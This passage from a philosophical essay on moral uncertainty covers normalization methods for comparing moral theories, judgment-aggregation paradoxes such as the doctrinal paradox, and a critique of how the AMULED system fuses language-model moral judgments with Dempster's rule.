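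The charity wins easily, and it would still win if we multiplied the second theory's scores by 30, though not by 34. Makins proposes that the winner ask, for each theory, how strongly she would desire each option if that theory were true. The answers all measure her own desires, so they are on one scale. The method also covers a code that assigns no scores, such as the Ten Commandments. Suppose she would want the charity to have the money at strength 60 and her family at 50 if the impartial theory were true, and at 20 and 80 if the other theory were true. The family then wins by 68 to 36.

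This removes the exchange-rate problem by changing what the numbers measure. Makins intends the desires to balance moral commitment against other concerns, including self-interest. So a selfish person might desire an option less than its alternative on either supposition, even though both theories rank it higher. The combination would then violate pairwise unanimity. That may be acceptable in an account of how to pursue one's aims, but it may not be for someone who wants to know what a conscientious person would do.

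### Giving each theory the same influence

Someone who thinks that there is no correct exchange rate can still choose one by a neutral rule. Lockhart proposed range normalization, which gives every theory the same gap between its best and worst available options. He compared it to giving every voter one vote, however strongly each of them feels. With the worst option at 0 and the best at 1, the formula is

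new score = (old score − worst score) ÷ (best score − worst score)

Variance normalization equalizes the spread of the scores instead:

new score = (old score − average score) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, proposes giving each theory the same number of points to distribute:

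new score = old score × fixed sum ÷ total of the theory's old scores

Applied to Susan's original choice at equal credence, with a fixed sum of 100, these methods give the following averages.

| Method | A: all to Anne | B: split | C: all to Charlotte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Variance | −0.34 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Fixed sum | 35.3 | 44.5 | 20.2 |

Splitting the drug comes out ahead under range, variance and fixed-sum normalization, as we would expect, since it wins at a wide range of rates. The 34-unit split still wins under range and variance normalization, but under fixed-sum normalization, giving everything to Anne wins by 41.2 to 35.8. The choice of method matters most in the cases where Susan needs help.

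Leicht wants a method that gives theories equal influence but lets the stakes of a choice differ between them. In his example, a consequentialist theory scores telling a white lie at 8 and not telling it at 5, while a duty-based theory scores them at 0 and 10. Range normalization would make this a tie at equal credence. If each theory's scores are instead scaled to sum to 100, the consequentialist scores become 61.5 and 38.5, the duty-based scores become 0 and 100, and honesty wins by an average of 69.2 to 30.8. But if the consequentialist scores are on an interval scale, we can subtract 5 from both without changing the theory. The resulting scores of 3 and 0 become 100 and 0, and the two options tie. Both versions meet Leicht's requirement that scores be zero or more. The verdict can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of zero, unless the theories have a real zero or we add a rule for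 where to put it.

Range normalization passes the rescaling test, since it undoes any change of unit or zero, but MacAskill and colleagues argue that it gives some theories far too much influence. Suppose someone has 1 per cent credence in a theory that classes every act as either absolutely wrong or permissible, and classes lying as wrong. The rest of her credence is in a utilitarian theory whose worst possible outcome is ten billion people living in agony. If we normalize over all possible options, lying becomes as bad on the first theory as that outcome is on the second, so she must not lie to a murderer to save her family.

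They prefer variance normalization, partly because of how they measure influence. A theory on which all options are equally good would never affect a decision, so they measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from uniform. If each option is treated as a dimension, that distance is proportional to the standard deviation. They also report a proof that the same method results from requiring that a tiny increase in credence raise expected choiceworthiness equally for every theory.

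None of this shows that normalized scores reflect how theories really compare. One theory might count only humans, and another might also count animals, each for half as much as a human. Both should value a world of 100 humans at 100. If the other possibilities are an empty world and a world with those humans and 800 animals, the first theory's scores run from 0 to 100 and the second's from 0 to 500. Range normalization divides the second theory's scores by five to match the first's range, so the 100 humans are worth only 20. Someone who came to care about animals would have to conclude that humans mattered a fifth as much as she had thought. MacAskill and colleagues therefore use variance normalization only for incomparable theories. The fused score is then only the result of a procedure that treats the theories alike, not an estimate of how choiceworthy an option is, because the theories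 share no quantity to estimate.

### How an unwanted option can change the winner

Normalizing over the available options makes the exchange rate between theories depend on what those options are. Suppose someone has 0.55 credence in theory 1 and 0.45 in theory 2. Option A scores 1 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2, while option B scores 0 and 1. Range normalization, which rescales each theory's scores to run from 0 to 1, leaves these scores unchanged, so A wins by 0.55 to 0.45. Adding option C, which scores −9 on theory 1 and 0.5 on theory 2, raises B's normalized score on theory 1 from 0 to 0.9, so B now beats A by 0.945 to 0.55.

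| Option | Theory 1, normalized | Theory 2, normalized | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.945 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.225 |

Adding C makes B win, even though C is worse than B on both theories and nobody would choose it. C scores so low on theory 1 that the difference between A and B on that theory becomes small by comparison. Variance normalization reverses the choice in the same way. With a fixed exchange rate between the theories, adding C could never make B beat A.

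Even redescribing an option can change how much influence a theory has. MacAskill and colleagues give a case with four options in which both theories have a variance of 54. If we count the fourth option as two, because it can be done in two trivially different ways, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the second theory loses influence. They propose assigning each option a size, or measure, and dividing it when we divide the option. This solves the counting problem, but the sizes don't follow from the theories, so somebody has to choose them.

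Normalizing over every conceivable option would end the dependence on the menu, but nobody could carry out the calculation. That is one reason why MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to use only the available options. They aren't sure how serious the reversals are. They argue that the method isn't meant to describe how the theories truly compare, so there is no contradiction when the rate changes. I find that less reassuring than they do. The person in the example has learned nothing about A, B or either theory, so it is hard to see why a conscientious person would change her mind.

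### Theories without exact amounts

Theories that only rank options raise a separate problem. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively suggest giving such a theory Borda points and normalizing their variance along with that of other theories' scores. Carr objects that assigning these numbers treats the theory as if it measured how much better one option is than another. She also doubts that a credible theory could contain nothing but a ranking. Such a theory might rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, without implying that the second gap is any larger than the first.

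Carr thinks many of these theories have imprecise amounts, which we can represent with several sets of scores. The numbers below give the same averages as her example, which has two equally likely theories, each with two acceptable sets of scores.

| Option | Theory 1, set x | Theory 1, set y | Theory 2, set x | Theory 2, set y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose an option is permissible if it has the highest average on at least one pairing of the sets. If we pair x with x and y with y, A wins the first by 4.5 to 1 and B wins the second by 2 to 0, so both are permissible. If we pair x with y and y with x, A wins both, by 2.5 to 1.5 and 2 to 1.5, so only A is permissible. Nothing in either theory determines which of its sets belongs with which set of the other. Carr worries that combining the theories forces us to treat parts of the model as real when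 nothing in morality corresponds to them.

We could use all four pairings, which would make both options permissible here. Carr points out that this sometimes discards information. Suppose two theories agree exactly about the value of self-realization, but only one of them also values happiness. An option that produces both should score higher on that theory than on the other, however imprecise the scores, but some of the pairings would reverse this. Her argument assumes that we can solve the general problem of exchange rates, which she calls the easy one.

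Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, goes further, presenting impossibility results on which expected moral choiceworthiness is undefined, given minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is. He also concludes that any theory of how to decide under moral uncertainty must have pathological results. If so, switching from weighted sums to My Favourite Theory or bargaining would not help. The result would suit critics such as Harman, who deny that moral doubt usually affects what we should do. Defenders of hedging can reject one of the assumptions or decide which pathology to accept. They can also ask why Susan's expected scores should be undefined when those for Greg's drugs are not, since both are equally easy to calculate.

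### When one theory swamps the rest

A common scale can be worse than none if it makes one theory's stakes far larger than another's. MacAskill and colleagues discuss Hedden's example of a policy that would increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by happiness per person, and total utilitarianism by the sum. If everyone starts with one unit of happiness, the average falls by half a unit while the total rises from 6 billion to 12 billion. If we take the units at face value, total utilitarianism has 12 billion times as much at stake. Someone should therefore adopt the policy unless she is more than 99.99999999 per cent sure that average utilitarianism is true.

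When swamping occurs, at least one theory still endorses the verdict. In this case, total utilitarianism ranks the policy best. The problem seems to be that the person may be almost certain that this theory is false. Makins distinguishes this from the problem of infinite values, which can leave an expected score undefined. With swamping, the score can be calculated, but the verdict is hard to accept. Makins also observes that swamping results from the sensitivity to stakes that makes weighted sums attractive.

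MacAskill and colleagues accept some swamping. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists did the calculations, that unlikely hypothesis would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value. Nobody would have decided that the end of the world must be less bad than it seemed, just so that other hypotheses could affect the estimate. MacAskill and colleagues add that if tiny probabilities of huge outcomes shouldn't govern our decisions, that is a problem for decision theory in general.

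The reply is convincing when the theories clearly share a unit. Suppose one theory counts only people who already exist and another counts future people too. MacAskill and colleagues put the present population at 7 billion and the expected number of future people at 10 trillion or more, so the stakes can be over a thousand times as high under the second theory. Both theories give an existing person's welfare the same weight, so this difference in stakes is as real as it was for Teller.

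Average and total utilitarianism agree about the value of one person's happiness in a world that contains only that person, and taking their units at face value amounts to matching them there. If we matched them in a world of 6 billion people instead, a one-unit change in the average would count as much as 6 billion units of total happiness. The policy would then lose 3 billion units on average utilitarianism and gain 6 billion on total utilitarianism, so anyone more than two-thirds confident of average utilitarianism should reject it. Unlike Teller's hypothesis, which his colleagues could check with physics, the choice of population can't be settled by calculation.

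## Combining reasons instead of conclusions

Once two theories share a unit, someone who combines them still has to decide what to average. The examples so far combined only the final score each theory gave each option. A person could instead combine the theories' answers to smaller questions, such as whether an animal matters morally and how much a rescue would help it, and then work out one verdict from the combined answers. This method takes account of the theories' reasons as well as their conclusions, but it can contradict a conclusion that all the theories share, which a positively weighted sum of their final scores never does.

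### Courts that vote on issues or on outcomes

Legal scholars noticed this problem first. In *Unpacking the Court* (1986), Kornhauser and Sager complained that theories of judging describe one judge working alone, although appeal judges almost always sit in panels. They argued that a panel of coherent judges need not produce a coherent body of law. In *The One and the Many* (1993), they examined what they called the doctrinal paradox. Suppose a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges disagree as follows.

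| Judge | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The defendant wins by two votes to one if the judges vote on the outcome, but loses if they vote on each issue and apply the law to the results. The majority's three answers are inconsistent, even though no judge has reasoned badly.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. They assume a group of at least two people who judge two independent claims, P and Q, along with "both P and Q" and "not both". Each person's judgements are complete (she accepts every claim or its negation), consistent (she never accepts both), and deductively closed (she accepts whatever follows from the claims she accepts). The group's method must meet three conditions:

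- **Universal domain:** it works for every possible combination of such judgements.
- **Anonymity:** it gives the same result if members swap judgements with one another.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgement on a claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

No method that meets these conditions always gives the group judgements that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. The judges' case contains most of the proof. Let P be "there was a valid contract" and Q "the defendant broke it". Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q". Since each claim has two supporters, anonymity and systematicity require the court to accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "both P and Q", which implies P, a claim it has rejected.

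A group can avoid this problem only by dropping a requirement. It can let one member decide everything, which breaks anonymity. My Favourite Theory does something similar, taking both the reasons and the verdict from a single theory. A group can also withhold judgement on claims that lack overwhelming support, but then it often can't decide. Or it can vote on the premises and infer the conclusion, which breaks systematicity. This last option looks the most principled, because the group's reasons then support its verdict. In the contract case, one judge also agrees with that verdict.

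### A wrong that no theory recognizes

With three premises, the verdict can be one that none of the theories endorses. Suppose a laboratory wants to kill a mouse painlessly for an experiment. According to each of three moral theories, the killing is wrong if and only if the same three conditions all hold, but the theories differ on which conditions hold.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 | Majority |
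|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice matter morally | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A painless death harms a mouse | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The knowledge gained is too slight to justify harming a being that matters | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Killing the mouse is wrong** | No | No | No | *Yes, by inference* |

Killing the mouse is permissible on every theory. On theory 1 the experiment is important enough to justify it, on theory 2 the mouse loses nothing by dying, and on theory 3 mice don't count. But each condition for the killing to be wrong has a two-thirds majority, so anyone who first settles each condition by majority must conclude that killing the mouse is wrong.

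List and Pettit describe the same pattern in an employee-owned company whose workers are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities think the danger is serious, that the device would work and that they could bear the loss, yet every employee opposes the purchase.

This is a worse failure than any in Susan's case, where the theories disagreed about what to do instead of splitting the vial. In the mouse case, all the theories permit the act, but combining their reasons produces a prohibition.

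Requiring more than a simple majority can prevent this. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, explains that with three conditions, each should need more than two-thirds support. If all three pass, fewer than a third of the members reject each one. Those three minorities can't include everyone, so at least one member accepts all three conditions and agrees with the verdict.

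The remedy fails for slightly more complicated moral rules. Suppose an act is wrong if and only if it has at least two of four bad features. On theory 1 it has the first and fourth, on theory 2 the second and fourth, and on theory 3 the third and fourth. The act is wrong on all three theories, but it has only the fourth feature on a majority of them, so the combined verdict is that it isn't wrong. Nehring proves that adjusting the thresholds can't solve the problem for this rule, because any method that settles each feature separately will sometimes overturn a unanimous verdict, unless it always follows the same theory.

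### The same failure with numbers

Averages can fail in the same way. Suppose helping a creature means giving up 1 unit of value, and two equally credible theories disagree about how likely the creature is to matter morally and how much it would benefit from the help if it does matter.

| | Chance that it matters | Benefit if it does | Expected benefit | After the cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
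| Theory 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Theory 2 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Averaged inputs | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | +1.5 |

On both theories, helping does slightly more harm than good. Averaging their conclusions gives −0.1, so the person shouldn't help. If she first averages the chance and the benefit separately, as she might in a spreadsheet with a cell for each, she gets 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5, which implies she should help. The error comes from averaging before multiplying. It isn't the additive fallacy, since each theory correctly multiplies the two factors.

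With two equally weighted theories, the gap between the two methods is a quarter of the difference in chances times the difference in benefits, or 0.8 × 8 ÷ 4 = 1.6. It disappears if the theories agree on either factor. It is so large here because the theory with the higher chance has the lower benefit, and averaging the two factors separately ignores which chance belongs with which benefit. Unequal credences don't help much, since the averaged inputs favour helping whenever her credence in theory 1 is between about 1.6 and 98.4 per cent.

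Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered a group that forms its probabilities using only its members' probabilities, and its values using only its members' values, then maximizes expected value. Suppose the group must adopt its members' probabilities when they all agree, and must never choose an option when everyone prefers another. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that the only way to guarantee both is to let one member dictate the group's probabilities.

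Even always using one theory's probabilities may not preserve the shared conclusion. If the person takes theory 1's chance but still averages the benefits, she gets 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5, which is further from that conclusion than before. She would have to take theory 1's benefit too, and would then just be following theory 1.

Agreement about values doesn't remove the problem if the verdict depends on two uncertain events. In Nehring's example, two business partners are considering an investment that pays back ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. One partner gives the first event a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, while the other reverses the figures. Both therefore put the chance of success at 9 per cent, just short of the 10 per cent needed to break even. Averaging the partners' probabilities for each event first gives 0.5 for both events and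 a 25 per cent chance of success, which makes the investment look excellent.

Nehring points out that geometric means would preserve the partners' agreement. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. For 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.3, and 0.3 × 0.3 is 9 per cent again. Similarly, the creature would have a 0.3 chance of mattering and a benefit of 3, so helping would score 0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.1. But the same method gives a 0.3 chance that the creature *doesn't* matter, so the two chances add up to 0.6 instead of 1. Scaling them up to 0.5 each brings back the original problem.

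More recent work confirms that there is no easy repair of this kind. Dietrich (2021) shows in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that, under some modest further conditions, a group that maximizes expected value and updates its beliefs correctly on new evidence must average values in the ordinary way and combine probabilities geometrically. For the creature, this gives a benefit of 5 and, after scaling, a probability of 0.5, so the group would help.

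### Whether agreement for incompatible reasons counts

Someone who combines reasons first can reply that the theories' agreement carries little weight. On theory 1, the person shouldn't help because the benefit is tiny, and on theory 2 because the creature almost certainly doesn't matter. Each theory contradicts the other's reason. Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016) calls such agreement "spurious unanimity" and criticizes the principle that society must adopt any preference all its members share. Mongin thinks the principle should apply only when the members also share their reasons. He considers his objection especially strong when people differ about both probabilities and values, as the two theories do here.

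An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each expects to win. At least one is mistaken, so a mediator has little reason to respect their agreement. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler show that if we weaken the unanimity condition to apply only where people agree about the relevant probabilities, a society can average its members' beliefs and values separately without making anyone a dictator.

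Mongin's objection is weaker when applied to moral theories than to countries at war. One side will lose the war whichever side's forecast is right, so the war can't be good for both. But if either theory about the creature is entirely correct, helping is a mistake, so a person who is certain that one of them is correct can conclude that she shouldn't help. The theories' reasons conflict, but she needs only one of them to be sound.

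The argument by cases assumes that each theory is true or false as a whole. Perhaps she has no reason to think so. If evidence about whether the creature matters has no bearing on how much help would benefit it, theory 1 might be right about the chance and theory 2 about the benefit. That makes four combinations:

| Chance | Benefit | After the cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | +7.1 |
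| 0.1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 0.1 | 9 | −0.1 |

If she finds these equally likely, the expected score is 1.5, the same as she got by averaging the inputs. So averaging the inputs is right for someone who thinks the two questions are independent, but not for someone who is sure that one of the original pairs is true. In the first case, a theory does endorse the verdict, because the second combination, which deserves a quarter of her credence, implies that she should certainly help. The two original theories agreed only because that combination wasn't among the theories considered.

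The mouse is a harder case. If someone gives each condition a credence of two-thirds and treats them as independent, the chance that all three hold is (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent. She should therefore take seriously a theory on which killing the mouse is wrong, but still be about 70 per cent confident that it isn't. Treating each two-thirds majority as a plain "yes" ignores her doubts, which add up with each condition. If she maximizes expected choiceworthiness, she should spare the mouse only if wrongly killing it would be more than about 2.4 times as bad as needlessly sparing it.

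Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, make a similar point about a panel of experts who must decide whether to cut car emissions drastically. The cuts are worthwhile only if severe warming is coming and no new technology will prevent it. An expert who gives each of these claims a probability of 0.6 would vote for both, but if the claims are independent, she should put the chance that both are true at only 0.36. Voting on the claims may be more or less reliable than voting on the policy, depending on how confident the experts are. Kornhauser and Sager conclude that neither method is generally preferable on grounds of accuracy.

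Nehring adds that it matters why anyone should respect the members' agreement. If the two partners are investing their own money, overruling their shared refusal looks paternalistic. But if they are trustees managing a child's inheritance, their own preferences don't count, and their opinions matter only as evidence. If evidence about one event has no bearing on the other, Nehring thinks the trustees may rely on the combined 25 per cent and invest. He accepts the odd consequence that either trustee, deciding alone with the same opinions, would be right to refuse. Someone combining moral theories is more like the trustees than the partners, because theories have no interests to protect.

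### Verdicts without a shared reason

Suppose three members of an ethics committee each hold one of the theories about the mouse, and they vote only on whether to allow the experiment. They allow it unanimously. If someone asks why, the committee can't answer that mice don't matter, that painless death is harmless, or that the experiment is important enough, because two of the three members reject each of these claims. Any complete explanation has to reject a condition that two members accept, and since the votes are symmetrical, there is no reason to reject one condition rather than another.

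Nehring describes a rule that keeps both the unanimous verdict and a consistent set of reasons. It chooses the set of judgements whose least popular judgement has the most support. In the mouse case, the rule always permits the killing, but it leaves a tie over which condition to reject. Under this rule, a change of opinion on one issue can also alter the group's position on an unrelated one. Nehring finds this troubling in a court, where the finding on negligence should depend on the judges' views about negligence. A committee using such a rule could announce a reason for its decision, but possibly not one that had led any majority to that decision.

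The lack of shared reasons also causes trouble when a group makes related decisions over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, they must vote on whether to cut other spending. If a majority votes against those cuts, the party has three majority-backed policies that may be inconsistent, even if each member's own views are consistent. Similarly, the ethics committee has given researchers no principle for predicting its next decision.

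Pettit therefore thinks reasons should take priority. According to Kornhauser and Sager, he holds that a group may impose a decision on its members only if it has democratically committed itself to principles that support the decision and the members have had a chance to contest those principles, so counting votes is not enough.

Kornhauser and Sager reply that some decisions need no shared reasons. Three friends choosing a restaurant can just vote, even if one wants good food and another wants a short walk. Moral questions are different, because people who disagree about them each think the other is mistaken. Even so, Kornhauser and Sager deny that the more general principle always deserves priority. They imagine three equal groups voting on whether to relax restrictions on abortion. The first opposes the change because it believes abortion takes a person's life. The second supports it on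 grounds of gender equality but rejects the argument from autonomy, and the third accepts autonomy but rejects equality. Two-thirds of the voters therefore favour the change, although two-thirds reject each argument for it. The supporters may be surer that the restrictions are unjust than of any principle that explains why, and in that case their shared judgement can itself be the group's reason.

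I think this reply identifies what should decide the matter. If the committee's members used the three conditions to judge the experiment, their agreement is only as reliable as their answers on those conditions, which conflict. Combining those answers then has some appeal, especially if the committee must explain its decision and will face similar cases. But if the members were confident from the start that the experiment was permissible and adopted their explanations later, voting on the conditions gives too much weight to the part of their views they trust least.

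Kornhauser and Sager propose that a court should choose its voting method openly in each case, by what they call a metavote. The judges would first discuss whether the issues are independent, how serious the consequences are, whether the result or the reasoning matters more, and similar questions, and then vote on how to vote. The ethics committee could do the same. But all three members would know that voting on the conditions would forbid an experiment each of them thinks permissible, so they would choose that method only if they cared more about having a common justification than about reaching the verdict they all believed was right.

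## What fused scores in machine systems measure

An ethics committee can discuss how to combine its members' views before it votes, but a machine's designers have already chosen a method, and the user usually sees only a number. To find out what the number measures, we can ask which kind of operation produced it. Baum and Slavkovik distinguish combining the values at stake, combining possibilities under uncertainty, and combining different people's preferences.

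These operations should respond differently to new information. Suppose an option scores 4 and a designer adds a second input of 2. If the 2 stands for a further benefit, the score should rise to 6. If it is a second estimate of the option's overall value, as credible as the first, the score should fall to 3. If the 4 and the 2 are two people's ratings, the result depends on the voting rule. Baum and Slavkovik's definitions require any rule for combining values to give a higher result when we add something morally positive, and the same result when we add something neutral. An average breaks both requirements, because averaging a 4 with either a 2 or a 0 gives less than 4. So averaging makes sense when we are unsure of an option's value, but not when we are adding up its merits.

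Combining evidence can also produce a result higher than every input. Suppose a patient has a 50 per cent chance of having a disease, and a positive result on either of two independent tests would alone raise that to 90 per cent. If both are positive, the chance is about 99 per cent. Some machine systems treat moral theories as if they were tests of this kind.

### Dempster's rule

Engineers often combine evidence from several sensors with a rule that the statistician Arthur Dempster proposed in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer later developed into a general theory of evidence. Each source has one unit of belief to divide among the possible answers. If all the belief goes to single answers, the rule has three steps:

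1. For each answer, multiply the beliefs that the sources give it.
2. Add up the products. Whatever is missing from 1 is the conflict between the sources, and the rule discards it.
3. Divide each product by the total, so that the results add up to 1.

Suppose the facts about the outbreak are unclear, so the pharmacist can't be sure which option is best even if she assumes that one of her theories is true. The first two rows below show how strongly she believes that each option is best on that assumption.

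| | Keep the promise | Split the doses | Send everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| If theory 1 is true | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| If theory 2 is true | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Product | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.495 |

Splitting the doses is almost certainly not the best option on either theory, yet under Dempster's rule it is certainly the best. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh raised this problem with an example about two doctors. One is nearly certain that a patient has meningitis, and the other is nearly certain that he has concussion. They agree only that a brain tumour is very unlikely, but the rule implies that he certainly has one.

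The zeros cause this result, because an option that gets a zero from one source has a fused score of zero, whatever its other scores are. If we change each 0 in the table to 0.01 and each 0.99 to 0.98, the split's fused score drops from 1 to about 0.005. A designer who uses the rule therefore has to know whether a zero from a source means "impossible".

The problem is milder but remains when no belief is zero. Suppose the beliefs are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 on theory 1, and 0.01, 0.49 and 0.50 on theory 2, with the split listed second. Dempster's rule multiplies the two beliefs for each option, which gives 0.005, 0.2401 and 0.005, then divides each product by their total, 0.2501. The split scores 0.96, although neither theory gives it more than 0.49. Averaging gives it 0.49. Both methods choose the split, which neither theory ranks first, but only Dempster's rule makes it look almost certain.

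When the theories assign belief only to single options, and none of these beliefs is zero, the rule still satisfies pairwise unanimity. If both theories give X more belief than Y, X also has the larger product. At equal credence, the rule gives the same winner as the Nash bargaining rule with a disagreement point of zero, because both rules multiply the theories' numbers. However, the Nash product is not meant to be a probability.

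### Whether moral theories resemble sensors

For sensors, even the extreme result can be correct. Suppose a machine has exactly one fault, which is A, B or C. One sensor rules out C and another rules out A. If both are reliable, the fault must be B, however unlikely it seemed from either reading alone. This reasoning assumes that both readings concern the same fact and that the sensors' errors are independent, so that each reading adds new evidence.

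Rival moral theories don't meet the first assumption. At most one of them is true, and if theory 1 is true, what theory 2 implies about the doses is no evidence about which option is best. The pharmacist should consider the two possibilities separately. In the milder example, the split has a 49 per cent chance of being best if theory 1 is true and the same chance if theory 2 is true. Its overall chance of being best is therefore 49 per cent, whatever her credences are, so 0.96 is the wrong probability.

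Someone could defend the analogy by treating moral traditions as fallible guides to a single truth. On this view, Kantians and utilitarians have each noticed something about morality, so their agreement on a case is better evidence than either judgement alone. That is a reasonable view of advisers, but Dempster's rule still requires their errors to be independent, and both traditions rely on many of the same intuitions. Engineers can also test a sensor on a machine whose fault they already know, whereas there is no comparable set of moral cases whose answers everyone knows independently of the theories.

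The rule gives no answer in Susan's choice between Anne and Charlotte. She knows all the relevant facts, so giving everything to Anne is certainly best on one theory and giving everything to Charlotte is certainly best on the other. Every product is zero, so the third step would require dividing by zero. Averaging gives an answer, but the split scores zero, even though its main attraction was that it fell only 2 per cent short on both theories. This happens because a belief about which option is best leaves out how close the others come.

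A fuller version of Dempster's rule would suit some moral theories better. It lets a source assign belief to a group of answers, then multiplies the sources' beliefs and assigns each product to the answers their groups share. Suppose one theory permits keeping the promise or splitting the doses, and the other permits splitting the doses or sending everything. If all of each theory's belief goes to the pair it permits, all the fused belief goes to splitting the doses, which both permit.

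### A software agent with five moral prompts

In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) apply the sensor analogy to a system called AMULED. A software agent first learns a practical task by trial and error, then adjusts its behaviour using rewards based on answers from a language model, GPT-4o-mini. Each of five prompts has the model reason entirely as a consequentialist, a deontologist, or a follower of virtue ethics, care ethics (which emphasizes relationships) or social justice ethics. For each prompt, the model divides one unit of belief among the agent's available actions.

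Dubey and colleagues take a weighted average of the five answers before applying Dempster's rule. Using a method that Xiao developed for sensors, they give less weight to answers that diverge more from the others, then adjust the weights by entropy, a measure of how evenly belief is spread within an answer. They then use Dempster's rule to fuse as many copies of the average as there were prompts. The result for each action becomes part of the agent's reward.

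Averaging the scores before fusing them removes Zadeh's paradox. In the first table above, the pharmacist's two theories would get equal weight, and the split's fused score would be 0.0002. In the milder example, the averages are 0.255, 0.49 and 0.255. Fusing two copies squares each number, giving about 0.065, 0.240 and 0.065, and dividing by the total gives the split a score of 0.65. That is lower than the 0.96 from applying Dempster's rule directly, but still higher than the split's score of 0.49 under either theory.

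Raising every average to the same power can't change the order of the options, so AMULED always ranks actions as its weighted average does. Dempster's rule only exaggerates the differences, and does so more when there are more prompts. With five prompts and the same weighted average, the split would score 0.93. The extra confidence would come from the number of prompts, even if the answers agreed no better than before.

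The treatment of dissent is harder to justify. Suppose four prompts give one action a belief of 0.8 and its only alternative 0.2, while the fifth prompt reverses these values. The plain average for the first action is 0.68. The dissenting answer's average divergence from the other answers is four times that of each agreeing answer, so its weight falls from one-fifth to one-seventeenth. The weighted average is then 0.76, and fusing five copies of that average raises the belief to 0.997, although none of the answers was above 0.8.

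That makes sense if a sensor that disagrees with four others is probably broken. But a moral theory can be right when four others are wrong, and here it loses influence only because it disagrees. The four answers that agree are also weak evidence for one another, because they all come from the same language model, GPT-4o-mini. If it misunderstands the situation, it may do so under every prompt.

The entropy adjustment also has the odd effect of giving more weight to indecisive answers. With natural logarithms, an answer that spreads belief evenly over four actions gets four times the weight of one that puts all belief on a single action, if the two diverge equally from the rest. AMULED's weights therefore measure a mixture of conformity and indecision. They are not credences, and they don't measure how important a theory's concerns are or how often its judgements have been right.

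It is also unclear what the beliefs are about. In the main text, Dubey and colleagues describe them as estimates of which actions are best, and the prompts ask for beliefs that add up to 1 across actions. In an appendix, they instead describe each number as a belief in a theory for a particular decision, with the numbers adding up to 1 across theories. Beliefs about actions could help someone choose what to do, but beliefs about theories would show only how credible or relevant each theory was for that decision.

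Using a belief as a reward changes its meaning again. A learning agent is trained to maximize its total reward over time. If each reward is the probability that an action is best, this roughly means maximizing the number of times the agent takes the best action. A choice on which someone's life depends can then earn no more reward than one where little is at stake. AMULED passes the rescaling test only because its calculation leaves out the size of the stakes.

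### What the experiments with AMULED show

Dubey and colleagues tested the system in two small simulated worlds, as Ecoffet and Lehman had done with their voting agents. In one, a robot crosses a grid of 64 squares to fetch milk from a room containing eleven babies. It should soothe the five who are crying by passing through their squares, and avoid waking the six who are asleep. In the other, a car drives along a five-lane road for 300 time steps. It should avoid collisions, change lanes as little as possible, and rescue elderly women trapped in the traffic by driving through their positions.

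AMULED came close to perfect on the ethical goals of the milk task, but didn't always find an ideal path. The researchers' hand-written reward, which gave plus 1 for each crying baby and minus 1 for each sleeping one, did better. Such rewards are harder to write for the driving task. With one that gave 400 points for a rescue and 20 for staying in lane, the car rescued the most people but changed lanes and crashed too often. An agent that learned from simulated human choices rescued about ten people and had about four collisions. AMULED rescued more people than that agent. It rescued fewer than the agent with the hand-written reward, but kept more of its original driving skill.

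Dubey and colleagues also compared AMULED's method with a majority vote among the prompts, the highest belief any prompt gave an action, and a plain mean. They ran 50 simulations for each. AMULED generally did best on the ethical goals, except for keeping lane changes low. The highest-belief rule gave results similar to AMULED's in the milk task, and voting led to a similar number of rescues in the driving task.

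The comparison with the plain mean doesn't show why AMULED did better. The agent's total reward also includes a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. Because AMULED exaggerates the differences between actions, its scores count for more relative to that penalty than a plain mean would. A fairer comparison would exaggerate the plain mean in the same way, by raising it to the fifth power and rescaling. Any remaining difference would come from how AMULED weights the theories.

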